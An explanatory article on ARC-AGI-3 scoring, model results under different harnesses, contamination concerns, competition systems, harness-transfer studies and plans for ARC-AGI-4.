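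ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. Half of the hidden games are semi-private, like the puzzles ARC Prize used to test o3. The other half are fully private and are used for the yearly competition. Scores on the public games don't count as official results. To show why, ARC Prize published a program that scores 100 per cent on all of them by replaying moves recorded from people.

### Counting moves

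Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed that level. A system's score for the level is

(h / a)²

where h is the baseline and a is the number of moves the system took. If people need 10 moves and the system needs 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it needs 100, it scores 1 per cent, although in official runs ARC Prize stops a system that has used five times the human median. Thinking is free, because only moves count.

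Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last has five times the weight of the first, and a system that plays the first three perfectly and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent.

ARC Prize writes that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100 per cent. The baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed it. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

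### Scores from March to November

At launch the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. A much simpler program had done better in a 2025 trial competition. It learned which moves changed the picture and scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games.

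| Date in 2026 | Model | Games | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |
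| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for the last three models come from ARC Prize and Faisal. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness used for Fable 5.2's 97.7 per cent in its list, but it was presumably the one that keeps reasoning, since the model scored 81.2 per cent with the standard one.

Many news reports in September compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that these scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8 per cent and Astra scored 62.7. But Constantin's title goes too far, because both the model and the harness mattered. OpenAI also preserved Sol's reasoning in one of its tests, and Sol scored only 38.3 per cent, though on the public games. Astra scored more than 50 points higher than Sol with either kind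 of harness.

The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness and lost by two points with the other.

### What each harness keeps

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard harness hindered GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness showed the model its past moves and brief notes about them but deleted the private reasoning behind each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. When the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 40 grids. People take about 50 moves to finish one level of a public game, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

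OpenAI turned on two settings. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of deleting the beginning. With both on, Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games and produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. With the standard one, the model decides which visible notes to carry forward. With the other, the Provider Adapter, it can use the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six reasoning settings.

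| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but mattered a lot with the standard harness, where the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize ran each setting only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

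The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, which was less than the $26,098 spent on the run that scored 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried.

### Which harness makes the fairer comparison?

The case for the standard harness is that every model gets the same simple interface, and that a future AGI ought to manage with it. ARC Prize at first refused to report official scores with any other harness because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who write software for it.

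Its evidence came from an experiment in which outside researchers built harnesses after seeing three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at zero on another. ARC Prize concluded that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. The example is less clear, because the researchers had seen neither game, so the harness helped with one unfamiliar game but not the other.

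OpenAI's settings are also a different kind of help, because they contain no advice about the games and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the standard harness puts them in a situation they have not learned to handle. People who play the games remember why they made their last move, and they would probably do badly too if they forgot their reasons each time and had only short notes to go on.

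OpenAI's argument is good, though the company has an obvious interest in the higher number. For a comparison with people, the harness that keeps reasoning is fairer. The standard harness measures something narrower, namely how well a model does when it has to choose what to write down. GPT-6 Astra developed a shorthand for this, with notes such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position. The standard harness has the advantage of letting testers read everything the model carries forward, whereas OpenAI hides the private reasoning from them.

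### A mathematician that could barely play

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score "scandalous" given what the model could do elsewhere. By then, Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades, and finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. In Codex, it had also beaten a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after Sol's training data ended.

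Two changes to the harness nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without any change to the model. In one game, where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six levels. Anyone who knew only the original score would have wrongly concluded that Sol could hardly learn or plan. Sol's score of 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 also fits the explanation that the harness lowered its ARC-AGI-3 score. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles don't involve a long series of moves, so a model loses much less when the harness deletes its reasoning.

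The harness only partly explains Sol's low score. Even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, ten points below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. It was worse than people at learning these games, though by much less than the official score suggested. The proof doesn't settle whether Sol was generally intelligent, because a specialised system might prove theorems and do nothing else. But a model that proves theorems, writes software and finishes long video games has more general ability than a score of 7.8 per cent suggests.

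Other models also did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 than on ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's results, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 and 2.6 per cent. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap between the two models on ARC-AGI-3.

### What did the models practise?

ARC Prize disclosed o3's training on public puzzles but gave no such information about GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra was trained on the public games or imitations of them. ARC Prize had warned at launch that developers could generate many lookalike games to train on. It intends its official results for models without special preparation, but it cannot inspect their training data.

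Nobody outside has seen the hidden games, so recordings of someone else's moves and code written for a particular public game can't explain scores on them. But practice with the format could still help. A model that had played thousands of similar games would know that the first level is a tutorial, that it should try every key, and that some objects probably work as buttons.

GPT-6 Astra's efficiency is consistent with practice of that kind. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. People spend some of their moves finding out how a game works. A player who needs far fewer either learns very quickly or has seen something similar before, and the score doesn't show which.

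A leak is also possible, as it was with the semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to keep the data but admits that some leakage may still occur. The difference between the two harnesses is some evidence that memorised solutions are not the main explanation. A model that had memorised the winning moves would need its earlier reasoning less, yet Astra scored 37 points lower without it.

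ARC Prize also checks for overfitting by comparing scores on public and semi-private games, but the comparison is hard to interpret because its descriptions of the games' difficulty conflict. The paper that introduced the test describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the semi-private ones. This gap is expected if the public games are easier, but if they are harder, Sol may have been familiar with them.

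### NVIDIA's 100 per cent

In August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out, NVIDIA (2026) announced a score of 100 per cent for AVO, an agent system built around Claude Opus 5. The system completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and played none of the hidden ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists the result among self-reported scores, which come from systems with internet access and no time limit.

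AVO adds a lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA first used it to speed up software for graphics processors, and says it adapted AVO to the games by changing only the tools and the scoring. This makes AVO more impressive than a program that replays recorded moves. But NVIDIA presents the result as a rise from 30 per cent, which appears to be Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games. If so, the two scores come from different games as well as different harnesses, and comparing them doesn't show how much of the 70-point difference came from AVO.

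Success on the public games may not predict success on hidden ones. ARC Prize reports that one winner of a mid-2026 prize round found that a system's results on the public games were not a reliable guide to its competition score.

### Competition systems

The competition uses hidden games and gives each entry nine hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access. The Tufa Labs team won in December with 72.56 per cent, and the main prize of $700,000 remains unclaimed. In the earlier prize round, the same team had found that hand-built tools for the games hurt its model, which did better when it improvised its own code.

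Frieder used the same open language model for the games as for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and reached 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Each agent tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code. The system does not train the model on the test games, so whatever it learns about a new game is in its notes and the current conversation.

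This answers only one of the worries about preparation. Frieder designed the software for ARC-AGI-3, and one of the submissions switches after six hours to a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning. A modest model can therefore score about 75 per cent with software built for these games. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent is better evidence of general ability because its harness was not designed for the games, though the model itself may have been trained on them.

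### Does a better harness help on other tests?

ARC Prize worried that a harness tuned on some tasks would fail on others. Tang, Wang and colleagues tested this on a larger scale in *The Trinity* (2026). They left Claude Opus 5 unchanged and had AI agents improve its harness on 28 training benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, chess problems and the party game *Among Us*. They set aside 18 other benchmarks before they began.

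The agents sorted the training tasks by the abilities they required, such as tracking a changing scene. They built simple practice worlds for those abilities, without copying the layouts or solutions of the real tasks, and revised the harness based on what went wrong in those worlds. The researchers report average gains of 34 points on the training benchmarks and 26 on the unseen ones after four rounds.

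Both figures are too favorable. They match the scores obtained by choosing the best version of the harness for each task in hindsight. The final system also had five practice runs on every benchmark, including the unseen ones, while the original harness it was compared with had none.

| Setup | 28 training benchmarks | 18 unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original harness | 39.1 | 37.5 |
| Harness after one round, no practice runs | 57.0 | 47.3 |
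| Original harness with five practice runs | 58.9 | 48.7 |
| Harness after four rounds, with practice runs, chosen by the system | 71.3 | 61.0 |
| The same, chosen with hindsight | 73.2 | 63.6 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows is fairer because both systems had practised and neither had the benefit of hindsight. In that comparison, the new harness gained about 12 points on both the training and the unseen benchmarks, so almost all of the improvement carried over to the unseen ones. Without practice runs, one round of changes added 18 points on the training benchmarks and 10 on the unseen ones, so a little over half carried over.

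Some of this is near transfer. Two of the 18 unseen benchmarks are real robot tasks that the agents had trained for in simulation, and others, such as a set of logic puzzles, closely resemble training benchmarks. But the unseen benchmarks also include poker and the adventure game *NetHack*, and a gain across such a mixture is hard to explain by tricks for one format. The system's score on ARC-AGI-3 also rose, from 41.0 in the first round to 53.6 in the fourth, but this is not evidence of transfer because ARC-AGI-3 was one of the training benchmarks.

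*Continual-ARC* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for an agent that learns from experience instead of getting a new harness. The agent used the model Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept what it had stored from earlier ARC-AGI-3 games. When it played those games again, it spent 13 per cent less than a copy whose memory had been wiped, but on new games it spent no less. These are early results for one model.

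### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score. The games always respond to a move in the same way and have fixed goals, unlike most problems outside a test. In September ARC Prize was considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

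Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027 and will test what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and coming up with new ones. ARC Prize accepts that AI can now work through open problems once somebody has stated them precisely, and gives the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

A test that asks for an idea its designers did not think of will be harder to score. In ARC-AGI-3 a level has a definite end, so testers only have to count moves and compare the count with people's. In the new test, the designers cannot write down the right answer in advance, so they will need another way to tell a good idea from a merely unusual one.
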